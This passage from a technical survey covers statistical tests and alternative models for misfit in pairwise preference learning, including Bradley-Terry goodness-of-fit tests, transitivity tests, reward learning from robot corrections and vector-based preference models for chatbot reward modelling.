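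The *critical threshold* is the smallest ε at which some test can keep its combined worst-case error probability, for false rejections plus missed misfits, at or below one half. With k comparisons of every pair, Makur and Singh prove that this threshold is of order

1 / √(nk)

Their test achieves this order, and no other test can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Detecting a misfit half as large takes four times as many comparisons per pair, or four times as many options with the same number of comparisons per pair. The total number of comparisons is about n²k/2, so for a fixed ε the total needed is proportional to n. The upper bound also holds when people compare only some of the pairs, if the comparison graph is well connected and the options have similar numbers of opponents. Both bounds assume that no probability is too close to 0 or 1.

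Makur and Singh's formula for the test's cutoff contains constants that are hard to determine in practice, so they propose a permutation test, which sets the cutoff by recalculating the statistic on reshuffled data. The permutation test also works when pairs have different numbers of comparisons.

The framework also treats "A against B" and "B against A" as separate comparisons, because a sports team may do better at home. A chatbot developer could do the same with the order in which people see two answers, and an order effect would then count as a departure from the Bradley-Terry model. Makur and Singh show that a weighted version of the squared misfit splits exactly into a part due to order and a part due to unbalanced moves, so a developer who records the order can separate the two.

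A misfit close to the detection threshold can still change a ranking. Makur and Singh construct probabilities at a distance of order 1/√n from the Bradley-Terry model for which the Borda count and the marker's time shares rank two options in opposite orders. If the number of comparisons per pair is fixed, the smallest detectable misfit is also of order 1/√n. However, the two options' average win rates differ only by order 1/n, so the options are nearly tied when n is large.

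The reversal also depends on how the learner fits the model. A maximum-likelihood fit with the same number of comparisons for every pair always gives the Borda order, so it could not produce this reversal. The time shares estimate the same strengths differently, and the two methods agree when the model is right. In the 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 example, they give the same ranking but different scores. The gaps between neighbouring options are both 0.42 under maximum likelihood, but 0.49 and 0.31 under the time shares.

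*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the approach to other link functions, including the one in Thurstone's Case V. The new test replaces the time shares with a maximum-likelihood fit, and the threshold is again of order 1/√(nk) when people compare every pair. The user must choose the link before testing, so a rejection shows only that the chosen link does not fit. In the example with 100 comparisons per pair, G² is 12.6 for Case V and 12.4 for Bradley-Terry, so changing to Thurstone's link would not improve the fit.

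### Which comparisons can reveal a misfit

A test can detect a misfit only if the comparison graph contains a loop, because scores can fit any probabilities on a graph without one. The test's degrees of freedom equal the number of independent loops, which is the number of compared pairs minus the number of options plus the number of separate parts of the graph.

Chatbot data with one pair of answers per prompt cannot reveal a preference cycle among answers to the same prompt, however many times people judge each pair. A reward model with shared weights may still fit such data badly, but that could be just because its class of rewards is too small.

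When each prompt has three answers and all three pairs are compared, the test has one degree of freedom per prompt. If the probabilities are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60, the 63 comparisons per pair calculated above add up to 189 comparisons for a single prompt. If 100 prompts all have a misfit of this size, a learner can add up their G² values and test the sum with 100 degrees of freedom. By the same approximation, three or four comparisons per pair would then give an 80% chance of detecting the misfit, although the learner should simulate the cutoff when there are so few. Testing each prompt separately at the 5% level would be less useful, because about 5 of the 100 tests would reject the model even if it were right everywhere.

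The comparisons should also be spread fairly evenly around each loop. In the 70% cycle, 300 comparisons divided equally among the three pairs give a G² of 49. Dividing them 8:1:1 gives only 21, because the two pairs with few comparisons make the loop sum less precise.

Singh and Davidov's tests can detect a misfit even when people have not compared all three pairs of any inconsistent triple, although Singh and Davidov state otherwise. In the earlier ring of four options, people compare only neighbours, so the graph contains no triangle. If the mean answer favours each option over the next by the same amount a, the least-squares fit gives all four the same score and leaves a residual of a on every pair. Singh and Davidov's formula gives 4 − 3 = 1 degree of freedom, and R grows with the number of comparisons. The same happens with binary answers. If people choose each option over the next 70%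 of the time, 100 comparisons per pair give a G² of 66.

Their claim holds when people have compared every pair, because any inconsistent loop then contains an inconsistent triangle. When some pairs have not been compared, longer loops also matter. Comparing only neighbours on a ring can be efficient. Suppose each neighbouring pair on a ring of n options is compared k times and deviates from the model by δ in the same direction. The loop sum then grows as nδ, while its noise grows only as √(n/k). The smallest detectable δ is of order 1/√(nk), so the total number of comparisons needed, nk, depends on δ but not on n.

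This calculation agrees with the lower bound for a ring in Makur and Singh's 2025 paper, once their distance is converted to an error per pair. Their upper bound for a ring is weaker and converts to about 1/√k. But a ring has only one loop, so the model fits perfectly if the log-odds sum to zero around it, even if people's preferences between options that are not neighbours contain many cycles.

### Choices from larger sets

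People sometimes choose the best of several options instead of the better of two. The Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to such choices, implies *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). This means that adding an option to a set does not change the relative probabilities of choosing the existing options.

*Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) shows that testing IIA in general can require a very large number of choices. Let d be the sum of the sizes of all the sets from which people choose. Seshadri and Ugander prove that, in the worst case, any reliable test needs a number of choices at least proportional to √d. If the test has to cover every possible set of two or more options, d grows exponentially with the number of options. With 30 options, √d is about 127,000.

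This is because IIA can fail in a different way in each set. People might follow it in every set except one combination of 17 options, and a test that must detect any such exception needs data about all the sets. The bound is for the worst case, so a test that looks for one specific kind of failure may need much less data.

For pairwise comparisons, the bound grows only linearly with the number of options. The n(n − 1)/2 pairs have two options each, so d is n(n − 1) and √d is about n, or 29 with 30 options. This matches the linear growth in the total number of comparisons that Makur and Singh's test needs. For a single large ring, Seshadri and Ugander's bound does not grow with the number of options, which agrees with the calculation above. Their exponential result is therefore no reason to think that testing a score on pairwise preferences is impractical.

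Several earlier tests of IIA turned out to be unreliable. In simulations, some often rejected IIA when it was true, even with very large samples, and often failed to reject it when it was false. Anyone who uses a goodness-of-fit test should therefore first try it on data simulated from the fitted model, to check how often it wrongly rejects the model.

### Showing that preferences are transitive

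All the tests so far assume that a model is right until the data contradict it. Iverson and Falmagne's 1985 test, which they applied to Tversky's gambles, does the same for weak stochastic transitivity. If it does not reject transitivity, the preferences may be transitive, or there may be too little data to show that they are not.

*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that weak transitivity fails, so rejecting the null is positive evidence that transitivity holds. The test measures how far the observed proportions would have to move to produce a violation.

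A cycle among three options can run in two directions: A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. For each direction, the test takes the pairs whose observed majority goes against the cycle and moves their proportions to one half. Moving a proportion f based on n comparisons adds 2n KL(f ‖ ½) to that direction's total. The statistic T is the smaller of the two totals, and with more than three options it is the smallest total over all triples.

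In the 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 example, the cheaper way is to move only the 60% for A over C. With 100 comparisons per pair, this costs 4.03. The other direction would require moving both of the 70% figures and would cost 32.9. Toyoda shows that the cutoff c for a 5% false-positive rate comes from

½ P(χ²₁ > c) + ¼ P(χ²₂ > c) = 0.05

where χ²₁ and χ²₂ are chi-square variables with one and two degrees of freedom. This gives c = 4.23, so the data just fail to establish weak transitivity. About 105 comparisons per pair in the same proportions would be enough.

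The table shows three tests applied to the same example. Strong transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least as large as both other probabilities. Its test statistic is the number of standard errors by which the observed 60% falls below the average of the other two proportions.

| Conclusion sought | 10 comparisons per pair | 100 comparisons per pair | Value needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
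| The Bradley-Terry model fails | 1.2 | 12.4 | 3.84 |
| Strong transitivity fails | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.64 |
| Weak transitivity holds | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.23 |

With 10 comparisons per pair, the data support none of the three conclusions. With 100, they clearly rule out the Bradley-Terry model but provide only borderline evidence against strong transitivity. Every additive model satisfies strong transitivity, so the data only narrowly rule out additive models with other link functions.

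The cutoff of 4.23 applies to any number of options. Testing more triples usually raises the risk of a false positive, but this test requires enough evidence from every triple before transitivity is accepted. Extra triples therefore don't raise the worst-case risk, though they do make transitivity harder to establish. Toyoda proves that the test eventually succeeds if the number of comparisons per pair, n, is large compared with (log m)/Δ², where m is the number of options and Δ is the distance from the true probabilities to the nearest violation of transitivity.

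In simulations with 3, 10 and 15 options and 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, the false-positive rate of Toyoda's test stayed close to 5% in the least favourable case, where two of the pairs were exactly tied. A 2021 test by Haddenhorst and colleagues, which requires every probability to differ from one half by a known margin, had a rate well above 5% in that case. The older test was generally more likely to confirm transitivity when the stronger option won 55% of the time in every pair. When that figure was 65%, Toyoda's test reached high power with fewer comparisons, particularly with 15 options.

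Toyoda's test requires every pair to be compared the same number of times, so it can't be used on most chatbot data sets. A positive result would justify ranking the options, but not predicting comparison probabilities from score differences. No test can establish the Bradley-Terry model in the same way, because the true probabilities could always deviate from it by less than the data can detect. A learner can at most show that the misfit is smaller than some tolerance, for example that no fitted probability is wrong by more than 3 percentage points.

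## Checks a learner can run during training

The tests in the previous section need repeated answers and closed loops of comparisons, which most training data lack. A learner can still look for signs of misfit while it fits a reward, but each sign has more than one possible cause.

### Inferring how well any reward fits

Most methods find the reward that best explains a person's input without checking whether it explains the input well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, added this check to a robot arm. The robot gives every path a cost, which is the reverse of a reward. The cost C is a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the table. The robot then assumes that a person guiding the arm chooses path x with probability

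P(x) = exp(−β C(x)) / Σ exp(−β C(x′)), summing over the possible paths x′

β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the lowest-cost path. Suppose three paths have costs of 0, 1 and 2 under one set of weights. If β is 3, their probabilities are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, and if β is 0, each has a probability of one third. If a person takes the highest-cost path, a β near zero therefore best explains that choice under those weights.

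Learners usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the weights. The robot first assigns equal probability to every combination of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each demonstration. If some set of weights explains the demonstration, the probability concentrates on that set at a high β. If none does, the probability spreads over all the sets at the lowest values of β. The robot then learns very little, because near β = 0 every set of weights makes the demonstration about equally probable. It can also stop and ask for help.

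All the sets of weights must have the same length. Otherwise, doubling the weights and halving β would leave every probability unchanged, so the value of β would be meaningless.

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, β was low for all weights.

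The method was less reliable in two other cases. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly inferred, with a high β, that people were trying to avoid the laptop. In the other case, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The ideal path under the robot's cost function went straight down and then along the tabletop, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature, but all 12 demonstrations together were enough to identify the correct weights.

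For corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it moves, the robot needs a faster estimate. It compares the push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the penalty on effort. If someone pushes the arm straight down, distance from the table explains the push well and β is high. If they push mostly sideways, a much smaller push would have lowered the arm as far, so β is low. The robot converts β into a probability that its features explain the push, and changes its weights less when that probability is low.

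In a study with 12 participants, Bobu and colleagues compared this method with one that learned from every push at a fixed β. When participants corrected something outside the robot's features, the new method ended closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. When the features covered the correction, the two methods performed about equally well.

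Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that misfit can be mistaken for noise, especially when the set of possible rewards is large, because some reward will then explain almost any single input. The robot needs many varied inputs to rule this out. A low β also cannot show whether the set of rewards is wrong or the model of how people choose is wrong. The gradual lowering of the cup illustrates the second problem, because people cared about the table but did not minimise the robot's cost. The experiments covered only simple movements with a few features.

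### Asking for the missing feature

A low β does not show what is missing. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, use it as a trigger for asking the person to teach the robot a new feature:

1. The person corrects the robot, and the robot estimates β.
2. If β is above a threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual.
3. If β is below the threshold, the robot asks for several *feature traces*. In each trace, the person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away.
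4. A neural network learns the feature from the traces.
5. The robot adds the feature with a weight of zero, and then updates its weights using the original correction.

Each trace provides many training pairs, because each position should have a higher feature value than every later one. A trace of 39 positions, the average length in one experiment, contains 741 ordered pairs. The network learns from them with the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to feature values instead of rewards. Additional pairs push the starts of different traces toward the same feature value as each other, and do the same for the ends.

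The researchers compared this method with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from complete demonstrations of the task. In three tasks, each with one missing feature, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using 10 traces per feature. Rewards built on their features were still more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

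These experiments tested whether people can teach a feature after the robot has detected that one is missing. They did not measure how often a low β correctly triggers the request. Bobu and colleagues also told the participants which features to teach. They note that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

### What would change for comparisons

Both methods use demonstrations or corrections. Bobu and colleagues list comparisons among the kinds of input to which the principles of their 2020 method could apply. The person would then choose between two options instead of many paths, and the choice probability would become

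P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward. This small change to the formula makes β much less informative. One demonstration can look inefficient under every set of weights, but one comparison cannot, provided the options differ in some known feature and the weights can be positive or negative. Half of the possible directions for the weights then favour the chosen option, and each of these explains the answer best at the highest β. Only answers that conflict with one another can lower β.

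Even with many answers, β may not reveal a misfit. If every option has its own score and the scores have a fixed overall size, β measures only how far apart the fitted scores are. The fit depends on each option's total wins, so β does too. In the running example, people choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 60%. β would be the same for people whose choices matched the fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly, even though the model would be right for them. Someone who always chose A over B, B over C and C over A would get a β of zero, the same as someone who answered at random.

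Repeating a question would distinguish these last two people, because the first would always give the same answer and the second would repeat an answer only half the time. A learner should therefore repeat some questions and compare the consistency it observes with the consistency β implies. If people are much more consistent than β implies, noise cannot be the explanation.

A learner with a known list of features can also ask the person to compare two options that have the same value on every feature. Any set of weights predicts an even split for such a pair, so a steady preference shows that something is missing from the list. The learner could then ask the person to order several options by whatever made the difference, which would provide the same kind of training pairs as a feature trace.

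### Predicting a spread of scores

Differences between annotators may also cause inconsistent answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is judging or what instructions they had. Its method predicts a distribution of scores for each response rather than a single score.

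In the *mean-and-variance* version, a network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. When people prefer A to B, the loss is

−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

This is Thurstone's law without the Case V assumption that every item fluctuates equally. In the *categorical* version, the network assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. In both versions, the spread represents differences due to hidden context rather than a lack of data, so it does not disappear as more answers arrive.

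The spread gives a measure of how much the hidden context matters:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

The r² value is the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. For example, if the means have a variance of 3 and the average variance within a response is 1, r² is 0.75, and hidden context accounts for the other quarter.

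The paper tests the measure on HH-RLHF, a data set in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The learner had no information about which instruction the raters had followed.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.77 | 0.53 |
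| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² is lowest for the combined data, as expected. But 0.53 appears in the table both for a single instruction and for the mixture, so an r² value is meaningful only when compared with those of other data sets under the same version. r² also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. If they are all about equally good, the means vary little and r² is low even if people disagree no more than usual.

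The spread can also show which individual responses cause conflict. The paper tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The categorical version did so for 32.1% when it ranked answers in the ordinary way, but for only 13.4% when it ranked them by the bottom 1% of their score distributions. Ranking by the bottom 1% lowers the rank of answers that score well on helpfulness but badly on harmlessness. The same change reduced the figure for the mean-and-variance version from 30.5% to 20.3%. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the categorical version's accuracy was 66.2% with either ranking, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

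A low r² can come from one person's random errors as well as from disagreement between people, because *Distributional Preference Learning* counts both as hidden context. A model that predicts a wide spread of scores can also still fit badly. The mean-and-variance version always predicts that the response with the higher mean wins more than half the time, so it cannot reproduce a preference cycle. It cannot fit the running example either, because if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, it requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time. The categorical version can produce some cycles, just as three dice can be numbered so that the first usually beats the second, the second usually beats the third, and the third usually beats the first. But both versions draw the two scores in a comparison independently, even though the same annotator judges both responses under the same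 instruction.

### Held-out loss and residuals

A learner can check the misfit more directly by comparing the single-score model with one that gives every pair its own probability. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, did this for rankings of 20 language models. The models answered 80 questions in eight categories, each in its original wording and four paraphrases. For every version of every question, a judge model compared all 190 pairs of answers. GPT-5 and a smaller open model, M-Prometheus-14B, served as separate judges. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model for each category, counting ties as half a win for each side, and ran four checks:

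- *Held-out loss.* They fitted the scores on four fifths of the questions and calculated the average loss on the rest. They then subtracted the loss of a baseline that predicts each pair from its own win rate in the training data. A positive gap means that the single score predicts worse than the baseline.
- *Deviance.* This is the likelihood-ratio statistic G² from the previous section.
- *Largest residual.* This is the biggest difference between an observed and a fitted proportion, in standard errors.
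- *Cyclic residual.* This is the share of the sum of squares in the cyclic component.

Huang and colleagues label a category "likely misspecified" if at least two checks give a warning, and "possible misspecification" if only one does. The table applies their thresholds to the running example, assuming that the sample proportions equal the true ones. The cyclic residual is in log-odds, and the held-out gap is an approximate expected value.

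| Check | Threshold for a warning | 10 comparisons per pair | 100 comparisons per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out gap | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| Deviance | p < 0.05, and at least 1.5 per degree of freedom | 1.2 (p = 0.27) | 12.4 (p < 0.001) |
| Largest residual | 3, or more than 10% of pairs above 2 | 0.7 | 2.1, with one pair of three above 2 |
| Cyclic residual | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Label | | Possible misspecification | Likely misspecified |

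The cyclic residual is the only check that gives a warning with 10 comparisons per pair, but it does not account for noise. If a judge chose at random between 20 equally good models, the Bradley-Terry model would fit perfectly with equal scores. Yet about 90% of the observed sum of squares would be cyclic on average, because 171 of the 190 independent directions in the data are cyclic. A learner should therefore not rely on this check alone.

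With GPT-5 as the judge, two of the eight categories were likely misspecified and two more were possibly misspecified. With Prometheus, no category was likely misspecified, but three possibly were. Huang and colleagues then kept only the sets of comparisons with the fewest short cycles, which left no category likely misspecified for either judge. However, when they kept the best 25 of 50 sets in each category, the number of possibly misspecified categories for Prometheus rose from three to four. The drop for GPT-5 is weak evidence that the filter removes errors, because discarding the most cyclic data is bound to reduce the signs of cycles, and a smaller data set also makes a warning based on the deviance less likely.

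The average held-out gap was slightly negative in every setting, between −0.001 and −0.007, so the single score predicted a little better than the baseline even where other checks gave warnings. This does not show that the model fits, because sampling noise raises the baseline's loss more: the baseline estimates 190 probabilities, while the scores have only 19 free parameters. With n independent training answers per pair, the difference is about 0.45/n, or about 0.011 in the unfiltered data, where n is 40. If every pair had the same average misfit as the running example, which adds 0.021 to the loss, the expected gap would be about 0.010, below the threshold of 0.02.

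Paraphrases also make the answers less independent than they look, which can inflate the deviance and the residuals. None of the checks can detect a stable bias, such as a preference for longer answers, because a single score can predict it.

### What accuracy and calibration leave out

Developers often report a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. In the running example, a model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair ranks every pair as the majority does. Its accuracy is 66.7%, the highest any model can reach on these choices, even with the true probabilities. But each of its three predicted probabilities is wrong by about 10 percentage points. Accuracy doesn't detect these errors because it depends only on which option scores higher, not on the size of the gap between scores.

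A model is *calibrated* if options that it expects to win 70% of the time do win 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. This does test the predicted probabilities, but only on average over all the pairs with the same prediction. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and all three beat a fourth option, D, 90% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives A, B and C the same score and predicts the following:

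| Pairs | True probabilities | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C over D | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the order of the two options is random, the first option wins exactly half of the comparisons for which the model predicts 50%. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though its predictions are off by 20 percentage points on half of the pairs. Its accuracy is 70%, when 80% is possible. A learner can't tell from the 70% alone that a better prediction exists, because 70% could be the limit if people's choices were noisier.

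Held-out data can also have the same imbalances as the training data. This is why the earlier fit to comparisons in an 8:1:1 ratio beat random guessing on new answers in the same ratio but not on evenly spread ones. Checking accuracy and calibration separately for each pair, annotator or type of answer would expose more of these errors, if each group has enough answers.

### Questions that separate the causes

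A modest number of extra questions can show whether a poor fit comes from noise, order effects, disagreement or a wrong model. For example, a developer could choose 100 prompts with three answers each and have two annotators each compare all three pairs per prompt in both orders, for a total of 1,200 judgments. The annotators should judge the two orders a few days apart so they are less likely to remember their first choice.

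A learner can check for *order effects* by measuring how often annotators choose the answer they see first. Without a consistent effect, they should choose it about half the time.

*Noise* shows up when an annotator gives different answers about the same pair. If there is no order effect and people repeat their choice 68% of the time, as in the study of personalised chatbot answers described earlier, no model can predict more than 80% of their answers. If a reward model predicts only 65%, noise cannot account for the missing 15 percentage points.

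*Disagreement* makes two annotators differ from each other more often than from their own earlier answers. If each annotator repeats 68% of their choices but the two agree only 55% of the time, they must have different preferences on at least some pairs. If they also agreed 68% of the time, noise would better explain a low r².

The developer can detect *a wrong model* by checking whether the log-odds around each closed triangle sum to zero, as they should if the model is right. If the sums are near zero for each annotator but not for the pooled answers, pooling is the likely cause. If they are far from zero for individual annotators, no single score fits even one person's answers. Two answers per pair from each annotator are far too few to judge a single triangle, so the developer has to combine the evidence from all 100 prompts, allowing for repeated answers from the same person.

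A learner can ask more questions about the pairs with the largest residuals, but it should judge those pairs only on the new answers, because among hundreds of pairs some will have large residuals by chance. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of people will choose A over C, and 60 of the first 100 do. If the next 100 answers are close to 70%, the first result was probably noise. If they are again close to 60%, the learner needs a different model.

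## Preference models that allow more than one score

If a model still fits poorly when people answer new questions, the right replacement depends on the cause. When preferences run in a cycle, each option needs more than one number. When the answers come from groups who want different things, each group needs its own scores. When some pairs are harder to compare than others, one score per option can be enough if the model also measures how hard each pair is to compare.

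The table shows which patterns each model can reproduce exactly. The three probabilities are for preferring A over B, B over C and A over C. The last column shows the snack experiment that Si discusses, where A is KitKat, B is M&M's and C is fruit snacks.

| Model | Cycle: 0.70, 0.70, 0.30 | Running example: 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 | Snacks: 0.84, 0.58, 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | No | No | No |
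| A vector for each option | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Groups with their own Bradley-Terry scores | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score gap divided by a distance | No | No | Yes |

All three richer models fit the snack data, so a good fit does not reveal the cause.

### Vectors instead of scores

Give option A two numbers, (a₁, a₂), and option B two numbers, (b₁, b₂). A *skew-symmetric* model predicts

log-odds of A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

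Swapping the options reverses the formula's sign, so the probabilities of A over B and B over A add up to 1. If every option's second number is 1, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

Now draw each option as an arrow from the origin. The formula equals the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. A therefore beats every option that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and three arrows a third of a turn apart form a cycle. These vectors reproduce the 70% cycle:

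- A = (0.99, 0)
- B = (−0.49, 0.86)
- C = (−0.49, −0.86)

For A over B, the formula gives 0.99 × 0.86 − 0 × (−0.49) = 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70. It gives the same value for B over C and for C over A.

A model that gives each option a two-dimensional vector can fit any pairwise choice probabilities among three options, provided none is 0 or 1, so a perfect fit to three options is not evidence for the model. Ten options have 20 coordinates, but some changes, such as rotating all the vectors together, leave every prediction the same. The model therefore has 17 free parameters to fit 45 pairs.

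*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula in a reward model for chatbots called the General Preference Model. A language model reads the prompt and one answer, and outputs a vector with an even number of coordinates. The predicted log-odds are a sum of terms like the one above, one for each pair of coordinates, with weights that depend on the prompt. With enough coordinates, the vectors can reproduce any table of log-odds.

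A model that reads both answers together and predicts the preference can also represent cycles. But to compare every pair among 100 answers, it has to read 4,950 pairs, whereas the General Preference Model computes 100 vectors. The pair-reading model's prediction can also change with the order of the two answers, which the vector formula prevents.

### Separating the score from the cycle

Two-dimensional vectors cannot represent a cycle together with a fourth option that beats all of its members. The arrows in a cycle must surround the origin, but all the options that D beats lie within half a turn of D. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that this pattern needs at least four coordinates. They therefore give each answer a score as well as a vector:

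log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + (vector term for A and B)

D can then have a high score while the vectors represent the cycle among the others. This hybrid is a General Preference Model with two more coordinates, one of which is constant. It makes a dominant option easier to learn, but long enough vectors could express the same preferences without a separate score.

The two parts match the score differences and the cyclic component of the Hodge decomposition only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the vector term also contained some score differences, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Its size therefore does not measure how cyclic the preferences are. Subtracting the average from every vector after training and adding the resulting score differences to r corrects this without changing any predictions.

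*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) describes a Bayesian model in which the log-odds of each pair are the sum of a score difference, a cyclic term and the effect of known features of the pair. A *horseshoe* prior on the cyclic term pulls small cycles strongly towards zero but leaves large ones nearly intact.

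A simpler prior shows how this limits the influence of noise. In the running example, the log-odds sum to 1.29 around the loop. Suppose the prior for this sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 10 comparisons per pair, the observed sum has a standard error of 1.17, so the estimate shrinks to about 0.54. With 100 comparisons per pair, it shrinks only to about 1.13.

The output also includes a probability for each level of transitivity, and a ranking that leaves options tied if the data cannot separate them. Okahara and colleagues report accurate estimates in simulations, but their two real data sets record dominance among animals, so they have not yet shown that the method has an advantage on human preferences.

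### What the gains over Bradley-Terry show

The clearest gains come from cycles that researchers constructed. Zhang and colleagues took answers rated separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, then created cycles by using different qualities to decide different pairs. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly in all four data sets, while Bradley-Terry predicted 50% to 63%. A single score can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so Bradley-Terry was often close to its maximum of 67%. These results show that the vectors can learn cycles, but not that people's preferences contain them.

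Huang and colleagues added a fourth answer that beat all three answers in the cycle. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, the level expected of a model that always picks the dominant answer and guesses on the other three pairs. It then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle. The hybrid model reached about 75% sooner than a General Preference Model with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy.

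The gains on ordinary benchmarks are less consistent. The table gives average accuracy for reward models built on two small language models, Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Most RewardBench 2 questions require picking the best of four answers instead of the better of two. For the richer models, the table shows results only for the vector length that performed best.

| Benchmark and base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
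|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The ability to represent cycles cannot directly explain the gains on RewardBench, because each question has a known better answer and a single score could get them all right. The vector models may have been easier to train. Choosing the best vector length on the test questions also favours the richer models. On RewardBench 2 with Llama, the hybrid's lead of 0.85 points is not much larger than the effect of design details. For example, the limit on vector length was supposed to help, but removing it raised the average by 0.58 points in one setting.

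Higher accuracy also matters less if the reward is a worse training target. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with each kind of preference model, and a GPT-4 judge compared its answers with those of a reference system. The General Preference Model gave a higher win rate than Bradley-Terry in all 12 comparisons. It also led to longer answers in all 12, which such judges tend to favour. After a correction for length, Bradley-Terry had the higher win rate in 10 of the 12.

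The hybrid did better on this corrected measure. Huang and colleagues combined it with a training schedule that starts with extra weight on the score and gradually brings in the cyclic part. In round t, the score has a weight of 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part 1 − 1/√t. With Gemma as the preference model, the corrected win rate was 44.75%, compared with 43.0% when both parts always had equal weight. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the hybrid with the schedule won 46.8% of comparisons, compared with 40.9% for Bradley-Terry without the schedule.

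Under this schedule, the cyclic part has no weight in the first round and only about a quarter of the score's weight in the third, when Huang and colleagues compared the methods. The improvement from the schedule could come from reducing the influence of cycles or from the larger weight on the score, so it is not evidence that cycles are a useful training signal. Training with Bradley-Terry scores multiplied by the same factor would help separate these explanations.

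### Groups with their own scores

A *mixture of Bradley-Terry models* assumes that the people who answer belong to a few groups. If group k makes up a share πₖ of the answers and has scores sₖ, then

P(A over B) = Σ πₖ σ(sₖ(A) − sₖ(B)), summing over the groups

In Condorcet's paradox, a third of the people hold each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If each group gives its first, second and third choices scores of 4, 2 and 0, two groups choose A over B 88% of the time, and the other does so 2% of the time. Overall, people choose A over B 59% of the time, and the same holds for B over C and C over A. The earlier limit of 2/3 on three-option cycles still applies, so the mixture cannot fit the 70% cycle in the first table.

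Even unlimited pairwise comparisons may not identify the groups if the answers are anonymous. Suppose half the people rank the options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, or if everyone answers at random. A developer looking for a compromise would need to know which population gave the answers, because B is everyone's second choice in the first population and A is in the second.

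*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), attributes to Qin and colleagues the general result that pairwise preferences cannot identify the distribution of preferences among different annotators, and that identification requires rankings of at least three answers. The example above supports the first claim when comparisons are anonymous. The second, as the survey states it, is too strong if the data record who made each comparison. In the first population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the second, nobody who prefers A to B does, so two comparisons from each person are enough to tell the populations apart.

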